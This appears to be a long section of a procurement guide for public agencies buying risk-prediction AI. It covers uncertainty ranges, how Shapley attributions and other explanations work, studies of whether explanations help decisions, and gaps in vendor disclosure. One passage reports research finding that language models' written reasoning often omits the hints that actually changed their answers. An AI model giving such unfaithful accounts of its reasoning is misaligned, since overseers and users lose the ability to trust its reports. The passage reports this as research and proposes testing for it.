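Plain figures can hide uncertainty, as some specialists would object. "The software will find 102 of your 160 tenants" sounds far more certain than tests in five cities can justify. Two of the analysts in the study by Crisan and colleagues similarly worried that too much guidance would create a false sense of security. Plain language can include ranges, so the table below gives one beside each estimate and lists what nobody has tested. It assumes that specificity ranged from 86% to 93% in the five cities and averaged 90%.

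| 4,000 county tenants over six months, threshold of 50 | Best estimate | Lowest to highest, if the county were like one of the five test cities |
|---|---|---|
| Fall behind (from the county's own ledger) | 160 | Not a test result |
| Fall behind, and get a call | 102 | 83 to 118 |
| Fall behind, and get no call | 58 | 42 to 77 |
| Would have paid, but get a call | 384 | 269 to 538 |
| All calls | 486 | 352 to 650 |
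| Calls that reach a tenant in difficulty | 1 in 5 | 1 in 6 to 1 in 4 |
| For comparison: tenants in difficulty reached by 486 random calls | 19 | Not a test result |
| Tenants over 75 | No reliable estimate | The software flagged 12 of 20 cases, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81% |
| Tenancies under six months | No estimate | The vendor excluded them. If they include 20 of the 160 cases, the 102 falls to about 90 |
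| Rural areas, and years after 2022 | No estimate | Nobody has tested the software on them |
| Meaning of "fall behind" | Four weeks' rent owed in the county | One late payment in three cities, a court filing in two |

The software does better than calling at random, even though most of its flags are wrong. A fairer comparison is with a simple rule that the office could apply for free, such as calling everyone who paid late twice last year. The office can test such a rule on its own ledger before it meets the vendor.

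The county's results could fall outside these ranges. Even if the county were a sixth city from the same pool, it would have a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range in any given row, because each of the six cities would be equally likely to have the highest or the lowest result. A rural county could fall further outside. The office might plan staffing for 19 calls a week, make sure it could cope with 25, and agree with the vendor in advance on who may raise the threshold if there are more.

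## Explaining individual outputs to users without machine-learning training

The results table helps the housing office plan its staffing, but an officer about to call a tenant sees only that tenant's result. Suppose the arrears software gives percentages instead of scores, and shows a 50% risk for a tenant called Ms Ward. The officer will probably want to know why the software gave that figure.

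The right answer depends on what the user needs it for. "Late payments" is enough to start the conversation, but she needs the dates to spot an error in the ledger. To justify the call to Ms Ward, she has to explain why the office rings everyone above a certain risk, which is the office's policy and not part of the model. If Ms Ward wants to contest the result, she needs to know which records the software used and where they came from. In some cases the law entitles her to an explanation.

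An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did, and convincing if the reader accepts it. Suppose the model put Ms Ward at 50% mainly because of her street, but the screen shows "three late payments since March". The officer would probably be convinced, even though the explanation is unfaithful. If the screen showed the street instead, she might find that odd, and her doubt could lead her to a fault in the model. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of clinicians' views, a senior doctor understandably preferred one method because it "fits with my ground truth", but a reader can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by checking it against her own beliefs.

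Even a faithful explanation can describe a bad prediction. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an explanation may be persuasive yet provide little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

### The main forms

| Form | What the officer might see for Ms Ward |
|---|---|
| Reason codes | "Late payments in the last 12 months. High rent for income." |
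| Feature attribution | "Late payments +25 points, rent share +15 points" |
| Counterfactual | "With one late payment instead of three, her risk would be 28%, below the threshold of 40%" |
| Similar past cases | "Of the 20 most similar past tenants, 9 fell behind" |
| Confidence statement | "50% risk. Few past tenants resemble this one, so treat the figure with caution" |
| Written rationale | "Ms Ward has struggled to pay on time this year, and rent takes up much of her income" |

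Reason codes, familiar from consumer credit, are standard phrases that the vendor writes in advance, each linked to an input, a fact the model uses. When the software scores a tenant, it ranks the inputs by how much they raised the score and prints the phrases for the top few. The phrases are short and consistent, but they leave out every input further down the ranking, and the software still needs an attribution method to produce the ranking.

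Feature attribution gives each input a number showing how much it contributed to the result. For images, the equivalent is a heat map that colours the areas with the most influence.

To find a counterfactual, the software changes Ms Ward's inputs a little at a time, reruns the model, and looks for the smallest change that takes her below the threshold. Usually more than one change would work. A smaller rent share might also take her below the threshold, so the vendor has to decide whether two fewer late payments is a bigger or smaller change than a five-point drop in rent share. The vendor also has to rule out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming ten years younger.

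To find similar past cases, the software compares each past tenant's inputs with Ms Ward's and shows the closest matches. A buyer should ask whether these include tenants whose outcome was the opposite of what the software predicts for her. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a skin-diagnosis experiment in which one version of the software showed only images with the same label as its prediction, so the examples would seem to support the prediction even when it was wrong.

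A confidence statement can help the officer judge when to take more care, though it doesn't explain why the software produced a result. It may be as useful as the other forms. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes user research in which explanations of individual predictions did not significantly improve performance compared with showing only the model's confidence.

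Written rationales come from a language model, which vendors can use in three very different ways. All three could produce the same sentence about Ms Ward. The language model can turn attribution figures into sentences, and if it does so accurately, the text is as faithful as the figures. It can make the prediction itself and then give reasons. It can also receive another model's prediction and write a justification for it, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. That justification is a plausible guess unless the vendor also supplies the other model's calculation.

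### A Shapley attribution for one tenant

The best-known method of attribution uses Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 published a way to divide the winnings of a game among its players. In this case, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between Ms Ward's predicted risk and an ordinary tenant's. If the model uses only two inputs, late payments and rent share (the part of her income that goes on rent), the calculation needs four predictions.

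| What the model knows about Ms Ward | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 10% |
| Late payments only | 30% |
| Rent share only | 20% |
| Both | 50% |

If the model learns about the late payments first, the risk rises from 10% to 30%, and the rent share then takes it from 30% to 50%. Each input adds 20 points. In the other order, the rent share adds 10 points and the late payments add 30. Nothing makes one order more correct than the other, so the method takes the average:

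Late payments = (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 points

Rent share = (20 + 10) / 2 = 15 points

Together they make 40 points, which is exactly the gap between 10% and 50%. With more inputs, the rule is the same:

Value of input i = average, over all orders, of (prediction with i and the inputs before it − prediction with only the inputs before it)

Calculating the values exactly takes one prediction for each combination of known and unknown inputs, which means four predictions for two inputs and about a million for 20. Software therefore often estimates the values from a sample of the orders in which inputs can become known, so the figures can vary slightly between runs.

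Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software treats an input as unknown by filling in other tenants' values for it and averaging the predictions. The starting 10% is the average prediction for that comparison group, the vendor's tenants in the five cities.

### What the officer may wrongly conclude

The figure "late payments +25" shows only how the prediction changes when the model is given that fact. The officer may take it to mean that late payments cause arrears, or that preventing them would help. Suppose Ms Ward has lost shifts at work, which explains both the late payments and the risk of arrears. If the office moved her due date a week later so that her payments no longer counted as late, the predicted risk would fall, but she would have no more money.

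A lower rent would leave her with more money, but the 15 points don't estimate how much that would help her avoid arrears. Tenants with a high rent share may differ from others in many ways, such as having less secure jobs, and the model learned from all those differences at once. To find out whether lower rents or payment plans prevent arrears, the office would have to offer them to some tenants and not others, ideally at random, and compare the results.

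The Shapley calculation compares Ms Ward's three late payments with an unknown number, represented by an average over tenants with many, few and no late payments. The 25 points are therefore not the amount by which the prediction would fall if she had no late payments. If the model predicts 15% for a tenant with her rent share and no late payments, the drop would be 35 points.

Wording can lead users to mistake an explanation of a prediction for a claim about cause and effect. In a cartoon that accompanies MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, a robot reports that a second floor "increases the predicted house price by $16,000". The word "predicted" makes this accurate. Without it, the sentence would suggest that adding a second floor raises a house's actual price by that amount.

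An attribution can also faithfully explain a prediction that is wrong. Correcting for the county's lower base rate reduces Ms Ward's prediction from 50% to about 27%. The starting point falls from 10% to 4%, and the Shapley values become 14 percentage points for late payments and 9 for rent share. The officer could not tell from the uncorrected model's chart that the prediction was too high.

Technical training doesn't reliably prevent such errors. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two common explanation tools, one based on Shapley values, and surveyed another 197. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. A vendor therefore can't assume that a housing officer without machine-learning training will read these charts correctly without help.

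### Why methods disagree about the same result

Shapley values are one reasonable way to divide the credit. A simpler method adds each fact separately to an empty record, and another removes each fact separately from the full record. Both can use the same four predictions for Ms Ward.

| Method | Late payments | Rent share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each fact on its own | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Shapley values | 25 | 15 | 40 |
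| Remove each fact from the full record | 30 | 20 | 50 |

All three results are arithmetically correct, but they differ because 10 of the 40 points appear only when both facts are present. Perhaps a tenant who pays late can usually catch up unless rent takes most of her income. Adding each fact separately misses those 10 points, removing each separately counts them twice, and the Shapley method splits them equally between the two facts.

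The comparison group matters just as much. If the software compares Ms Ward with tenants who have the same rent share, the starting point is 20%, late payments get 30 points and rent share gets none. An officer who saw that chart might think her rent was irrelevant.

Explanations are harder to interpret when inputs are related. Suppose a model uses late payments and ignores age, but younger tenants pay late more often. To calculate what age contributes, the software has to fill in the unknown late payments. If it uses the records of all tenants, age's contribution is zero. If it uses only tenants of the same age, learning that someone is 22 raises her expected number of late payments, so the software reports a contribution from age even though the model never uses it. The first result describes the model's calculation, while the second reflects a pattern in the data. A young tenant who suspects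 discrimination could get either result from the same software, and both are relevant to her complaint.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that leading explanation methods often disagree in practice, and that practitioners often resolve the disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. A vendor might do the same, or choose the chart that looks best. A buyer can't detect this from one chart, so buyers have good reason to ask which method and comparison group the vendor used.

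### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations are meant to let people see the reasons for a model's advice, so that they follow good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers have tested this many times, and the clearest results come from experiments that show all participants the same predictions and vary only the explanation.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction, and the formula used either two facts or eight. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's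 predictions, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A repeat with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual. The formula had probably distracted people from the apartment. For the housing office, a warning that few past tenants resemble Ms Ward might be more useful than a full list of her inputs.

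*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied people doing tasks such as judging the tone of reviews, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

Experts can also have difficulty using explanations to spot a model's errors. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on identifying the cause of patients' breathing failure. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they were right about 73% of the time on their own. A reasonably accurate model raised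 this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a heat map of the X-ray. Deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when they plainly showed the model's error by highlighting bone density instead of the lungs.

These experiments may not be typical, so it helps to look at the average over many studies. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations, a unit based on how much results vary between people, compared with no help. The gain was 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without explanations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Most of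 the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction.

Even that small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in the studies with the weakest methods and 0.05 in those with the strongest, where it could easily be due to chance. Attribution explanations had a small positive effect and counterfactual explanations had none, but the differences between forms of explanation were also small enough to be due to chance.

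Individual studies show the same pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps, but the gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 people diagnosed throat infections with an AI's help. They caught about 60% of cases whether the software showed its general performance, the contribution of each symptom or similar past cases.

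### Who gains from a written explanation

An average near zero can hide gains in some cases and losses in others. Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether skin marks were harmless moles or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI classified 10 of them correctly. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

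| Change in accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanation did best overall, but only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. At those rates, it would do more harm than good if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. Only about one in five of the arrears software's flags would be right in the county. The comparison is loose because a flag means a raised risk, not a firm diagnosis. Still, the housing office has little to gain from text that makes its officers more confident in every flag.

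The same researchers gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the doctors improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with a written explanation. That difference could be due to chance, and the written explanations did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu's interpretation that doctors check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas others use the explanation to form an opinion. A housing officer could be in either position, depending on how well she knows Ms Ward.

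Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help people make more accurate predictions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy barely differed between the groups. People followed the AI more when they saw a neutral explanation, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions.

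Screening proposals is closer to the work of a public office. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social projects. In the study, 228 people screened 48 real entries with no AI, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and written reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations alone improved decisions, but adding reasons made people follow the AI more often and removed the improvement. People followed more of the AI's mistaken advice to reject an entry. Advice counted as mistaken if it disagreed with an expert panel's opinion, regardless of how the project later turned out, so the panel could have been wrong about some entries.

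*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes from this research that the cleanest option may be to withhold reasons during screening. The housing office could withhold them while its officers make their first judgment, but it should keep them because a tenant who contests a result will need them. The order may also matter, since Xu and colleagues found that people did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis.

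### Cases where explanations helped

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Those who saw an AI diagnosis with step-by-step reasons were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw an AI diagnosis with little or no explanation. This result, from experienced specialists, is among the most encouraging so far.

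Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because asking the language model for step-by-step reasons raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. The step-by-step reasons had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format. However, this removed the cases where the AI's help mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for correct advice still favoured the step-by-step format. The reasons didn't help radiologists reject bad advice more often than a bare diagnosis did. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about 30% of the time with or without step-by-step reasons. With a list of five possible diagnoses, they accepted the AI's first choice 80% of the time.

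*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests why results vary so much. It reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people classified text with an AI's help. When people had to detect deceptive writing, all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. When they judged whether text was positive or negative, the explanations told them little they couldn't already see, and their performance hardly changed. By this account, "three late payments" will add little for an officer who has the ledger open, but a note that Ms Ward's rent share doubled in May might tell the officer something new.

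*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. But clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong, and explanations occasionally made them accept more wrong advice.

Rejecting more advice does not necessarily improve decisions either. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research in which people read short biographies and decided whether to accept an AI's guess that someone was a teacher or a professor. They overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words about the job. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. An officer who sees "age" on Ms Ward's chart may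 likewise reject a correct prediction.

Explanations help only if people read them. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as loan officers. They often chose not to see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the reasons could have revealed the influence of race or gender. They made this choice more often when their bonus depended on repayment.

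### Whether a language model's reasons are its real ones

A language model generates its stated reasons as it does the rest of its output, and nothing in the process guarantees that they match the calculation behind the answer. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the model had to give its prediction before its explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the prediction. The prediction was also the same across all three styles of explanation in nearly every case, so the tone was no guide to how strong the evidence was.

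Reasons that come before the answer are more likely to be faithful, because the model can use them, but they aren't always. Researchers can test this by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task. Their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other, plausible reasons instead.

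Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Companies have since replaced these models, so the exact figures may not apply to products now on sale. A vendor that presents a model's written reasons as its real ones should repeat such a test on the model it sells.

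A rationale that doesn't reflect how the model produced its output can still be useful if the reader can check it independently. If the housing office's chatbot tells a tenant that she has 14 days to appeal and quotes the paragraph of the county's rent policy that sets the limit, an officer can confirm the answer by reading that paragraph. The officer can't check a rationale such as "this tenant seems likely to struggle" in the same way.

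### What the vendor should document about the explanations

Buyers can test the explanation feature as a separate product. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) recommend that public buyers specify what the system must explain, to whom and at what stage, and then test it with typical users in realistic scenarios before accepting delivery. They based this proposal on a literature review and have not yet tested it. An entry for the arrears software might look like this, with invented results.

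| Item | What the vendor might write |
|---|---|
| Method | We estimate Shapley values from 2,000 random orders and show the three largest. We compare each tenant with all 10,000 tenants in our data. |
| Test of faithfulness | For 1,000 past tenants, we replaced the top-listed fact with a typical value and reran the model. The risk fell in 930 cases. When we replaced a fact chosen at random, it fell in 410. |
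| Test with users | We asked 40 housing officers to judge 50 past tenants each, half with reasons and half without. They accepted 70% of wrong flags with reasons and 62% without. |
| Known misreadings | The reasons do not show what causes arrears or what would prevent them. Some officers took "+25 points" to mean that 25% of such tenants fall behind. |
| When there is no explanation | We show no reasons for tenancies under six months, or when the rent ledger is more than seven days out of date. |

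The vendor's test of faithfulness is fairly crude, because replacing one fact can create an unlikely combination, such as a very low income with a very high rent. But the test could expose a reason that has nothing to do with the result. If the vendor uses a language model to turn the figures into sentences, it should also check a sample of those sentences and report how many include a reason the figures don't support.

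In the user test, the explanations made officers worse at rejecting wrong flags, and an honest vendor would publish that result. Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for such tests. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with empty ones and with none at all. The useful explanations improved performance, but a survey alone might have led the researchers to rate all three equally. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI With Large Language Models*, as Marusich and colleagues summarise it, people found written versions of Shapley charts more convincing than the charts 93% of the time. They also understood the model's reasoning better, but were no more or less likely to agree with it. A vendor that cited the 93% figure would not have shown that its explanations help people make better decisions.

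The housing office would struggle to run its own convincing user test. To reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, it would need roughly 1,500 judgments with explanations and 1,500 without, so ten officers would have to judge 300 past tenants each. A vendor can spread this work across many customers, so the office should ask for the vendor's results and use its own trial only to find misreadings, which takes far fewer people. It could show five officers Ms Ward's chart and ask each what would happen if she paid on time next month.

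The vendor also has to decide what the screen shows when there is no explanation. An officer could take a blank space beside a new tenant's name to mean that the software found no reason for concern. "No reasons available, tenancy under six months" takes up little more room, and with that message the officer would know to check the ledger herself.

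## What vendors disclose when buyers ask

The arrears vendor could answer all of the housing office's questions about data, testing and explanations without handing over its code or tenants' records. Real vendors usually supply much less. The most direct evidence comes from Kuehnert and colleagues, who studied 39 forms that vendors had completed for the GovAI Coalition by October 2025. They also spent about 20 hours interviewing nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, including a housing agency.

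### How the researchers marked the answers

Vendors answer the questions on the GovAI FactSheet in open text boxes. The questions on training data cover how the vendor trained the system, what data it used and how often it adds more. Sacramento County's copy of the form, *AI FactSheet*, asks which performance measures the vendor uses, how well the system currently does on them, and how the buyer can monitor performance once the system is in use.

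Two researchers with expertise in AI evaluation marked the answers separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They used a marking scheme from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit. It gives one mark for little or no useful information, two for partial information and three for substantial information. The researchers applied it to four subjects: intended use and its limits, governance, training data, and evaluation. The following example shows how it would work for evaluation, using invented answers from the arrears vendor.

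| Mark | What the rubric describes | What the arrears vendor might write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about testing, or reassurance without specifics | "Our customers report excellent accuracy." |
| 2 | Some information, such as a result without the method | "Our catch rate is 80%." |
| 3 | Method and results, who ran the tests, and when and how the vendor updates and repeats them | "Our staff tested the model on 10,000 tenants with five-fold cross-validation. The catch rate was 80%. We retrain and retest every January." |

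The last answer would probably get full marks, even though the 80% comes from random folds and the county should expect closer to 64%. The marks measure how much a vendor discloses, so a high mark does not mean the product is good or the answer is true.

Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 got the top mark. To get it, a vendor had to name specific tasks and also list unsuitable or untested uses, according to TechBetter's *New research*, a newsletter by the study's co-author Ravit Dotan. On training data, 22 vendors got the lowest mark, ten got the middle one, and the remaining seven got the top one.

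Vendors' answers about evaluation were worse. No vendor got the top mark, and 21 reported no results (the paper also gives 22 as the number with the lowest mark). Of those 21, 18 named or alluded to a measure, in effect answering only the first part of the question, but gave no number. None of the vendors that reported results had tested on a public dataset, so a buyer could not repeat a test or use the figures to compare two products.

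Answers on governance also gave little information. The form has a box where vendors can share anything relevant about their strategy for responsible AI, but many left it blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

### What an empty answer looks like

One vendor of software that detects objects in city streets wrote that it had trained the system on datasets "collected with proprietary methods" that exceeded industry standards. Another cited "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which could describe the training data of almost any language model. A buyer can't use either answer to judge whether the data resemble its own cases.

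A vendor of software for reviewing building permits disclosed somewhat more, saying that the training data were old project files from city permitting departments. A buyer therefore at least knows that the software was trained on the right kind of record. But the vendor did not say which cities, so a small rural county could not tell whether any of them had similar buildings or rules.

A good answer can be short. The vendor of a writing assistant got the top mark for training data with two sentences. It said that it trains on a random sample of text from free personal accounts, after removing details that could identify people. A public agency can infer from this that text from its business accounts should stay out of the training data, and can ask the vendor to confirm that in the contract.

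One chatbot vendor, describing its product's performance, claimed "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and positive customer feedback. Another reported a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, which is more informative because it shows a shortfall. But this vendor used "precision" to mean the share of answers that were correct and addressed the question, while the word usually means the share of a system's flags that are right. The vendor also didn't say how many answers it had checked. If it checked 200 and found 159 good ones, the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 85%. If it checked 2,000, the range would be about 78% to 81%.

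When asked about performance, some vendors advertised savings, such as cutting the time it takes to write a report by 70 to 90 percent. That figure is relevant to a budget, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the reports contain.

These 39 forms may not be typical of what vendors disclose. The vendors had chosen to take part in a coalition that promotes disclosure, so others might well disclose less. But the form is voluntary and often public, and a vendor might tell a serious customer more in private. The researchers also looked for each kind of information only under the questions most likely to produce it, so they could have missed a test result that a vendor put somewhere else.

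Experts marked the answers, and they knew what was missing. A purchasing officer might accept "high accuracy" as an answer, or be unable to use a full technical one. Kuehnert and colleagues treated enough evidence for an expert as a minimum, since an answer that an expert can't interpret is unlikely to help anyone else. The study shows that many answers fail this minimum, but it doesn't show how many of the better ones a lay reader would understand.

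### Why vendors leave things out

One reason for vague answers is that the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet doubles as advertising. The Coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so the form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. Vendors generally also have to complete the form to join the Coalition, whose reviews focus on completeness rather than accuracy or technical soundness. A vendor can therefore get listed with vague answers, which give a careful buyer less to object to than detailed ones.

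Some buyers encourage this. One public-sector interviewee did not care how the AI worked or how the vendor had programmed it, only how it solved the problem. This is reasonable for a busy official, who would still need test results to judge whether the product solves the problem.

Vendors also worry about public-records law, which in the United States lets almost anyone request documents that a government agency holds. "Everything's FOIAed", one vendor said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act, and added that an answer could go straight to a competitor. The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, one version of the template, warns vendors that their answers "may be made publicly available". Small firms without much legal support were the most worried.

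Vendors most wanted to protect their methods, such as the instructions they write for a language model or the way they adapt it with further training. One vendor called its methods "our edge".

Vendors' concern about competitors explains why they withhold methods better than it explains why they withhold results. A competitor can't copy the arrears software from knowing that its catch rate was 64% in new cities, though it could use the figure in its own sales pitch. A vendor that publishes 64% while rivals claim "high accuracy" might lose customers to them, so each vendor has a reason to wait for the others to publish first. Some of the 39 FactSheets were not public. Higher scores for those would support the vendors' explanation, but Kuehnert and colleagues do not report them separately.

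A vendor may give no test results because they were bad, because it never ran a test, or because its lawyer advised caution. Buyers would therefore find it hard to treat silence as a sign of poor quality, as they can in the economists' theory of disclosure. An agency that rejected every vendor without results would have ruled out more than half of these products, possibly including some good ones.

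### What the model's developer tells the vendor

Many vendors build on a model from another company, and they told the researchers they could not describe training data they had never seen. Some suggested the form should let them pick the underlying model from a list, since "everyone is using GPT" (OpenAI's family of language models).

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build their products. A developer could earn one point for each of 100 pieces of information it disclosed. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89% of the time, and the developers could respond before the scores became final. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

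Developers disclose much more about how others may use a model than about what went into it, a difference the averages do not show.

| Subject | Average of 13 developers | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer obtained its training data | 31% | 8% | 100% |
| Size, languages and subjects of the data, and outside access to them | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Basic facts about the model, such as its size and design | 38% | 0% | 100% |
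| What the model can do, and how the developer tested it | 40% | 25% | 75% |
| Risks, and how the developer tested for them | 32% | 60% | 100% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% | 60% | 80% |
| Safeguards and advice for companies that build on the model | 75% | 100% | 100% |

A vendor that built on OpenAI's model could get guidance on using it responsibly and protecting it from attack, but couldn't answer the FactSheet's question about training data. All 13 developers published terms of use and a log of changes. Twelve published results from tests of their models' abilities, though only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a vendor that quotes a benchmark score can't tell the buyer how much of the score might come from questions the model saw in training.

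The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Developers disclosed less, which explains part of the drop. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Part of the drop also comes from a harder test, because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary.

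One company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for firms that sell to other businesses. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers. Wan and colleagues accept that copyright lawsuits and competition give developers reasons for secrecy, but they conclude from the wide range of scores that disclosure is largely a choice. A vendor can also choose to build on a well-documented model, although it might have to give up some performance.

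The index covers models from the first half of 2025, which developers have since replaced. More recent evidence on open models, which anyone can download and run, also shows gaps in disclosure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none came with the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software. A vendor that runs such a model on its own computers may still know little about the data used to train it.

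However, missing information from model developers can't account for the worst FactSheet scores. A vendor can test its own finished product without knowing what data the language model was trained on. The vendor of the housing office's chatbot could write 200 questions about rent, have a housing officer judge the answers and report the result. Seven vendors got the top mark for their answers about training data and none did for evaluation, whereas training data should have scored lowest if secrecy among model developers were the main problem. This is only indirect evidence, because the paper doesn't say how many of the 39 products relied on another company's model.

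Vendors that build on someone else's model should also say which version they tested, and when. Six of the 13 developers in the index had not disclosed how they number new versions and retire old ones. If the chatbot vendor tests its product in March and the developer changes the model in May, the March result is for a product the housing office can no longer buy.

### Other markets and an earlier baseline

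Software for schools shows a similar pattern. *Opening the Book*, a CDT report by Quay-de la Vallee and Thakur (2025), reviewed public information from more than 100 companies that sell educational products containing AI. It used a different CDT rubric with eight subjects, including the underlying model, training data, testing and data protection. The average score was 4 out of 16. Each subject was worth up to two points, as Route Fifty's *New tool aims to help schools vet AI tech in education* (2025) explains.

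The school companies, like the GovAI vendors, tended to say most about what their products were for. They also did relatively well at making information easy to find and read, which is useful, but a clear and well-organised web page can still leave out the test results.

The two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different scales and covered different products. The school study also looked only at what companies had already made public, while the GovAI vendors were answering direct questions. The GovAI results are more discouraging for that reason, since asking a vendor for its test results does not seem to be enough to get them.

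Documents written for other developers have different gaps. The Hugging Face model cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* covered evaluation measures far more often than uses to avoid, while the FactSheets did the reverse. A developer choosing a model expects evaluation figures and can often download the model to check them. A public agency may not know which figures to expect, so a vendor loses less by omitting them.

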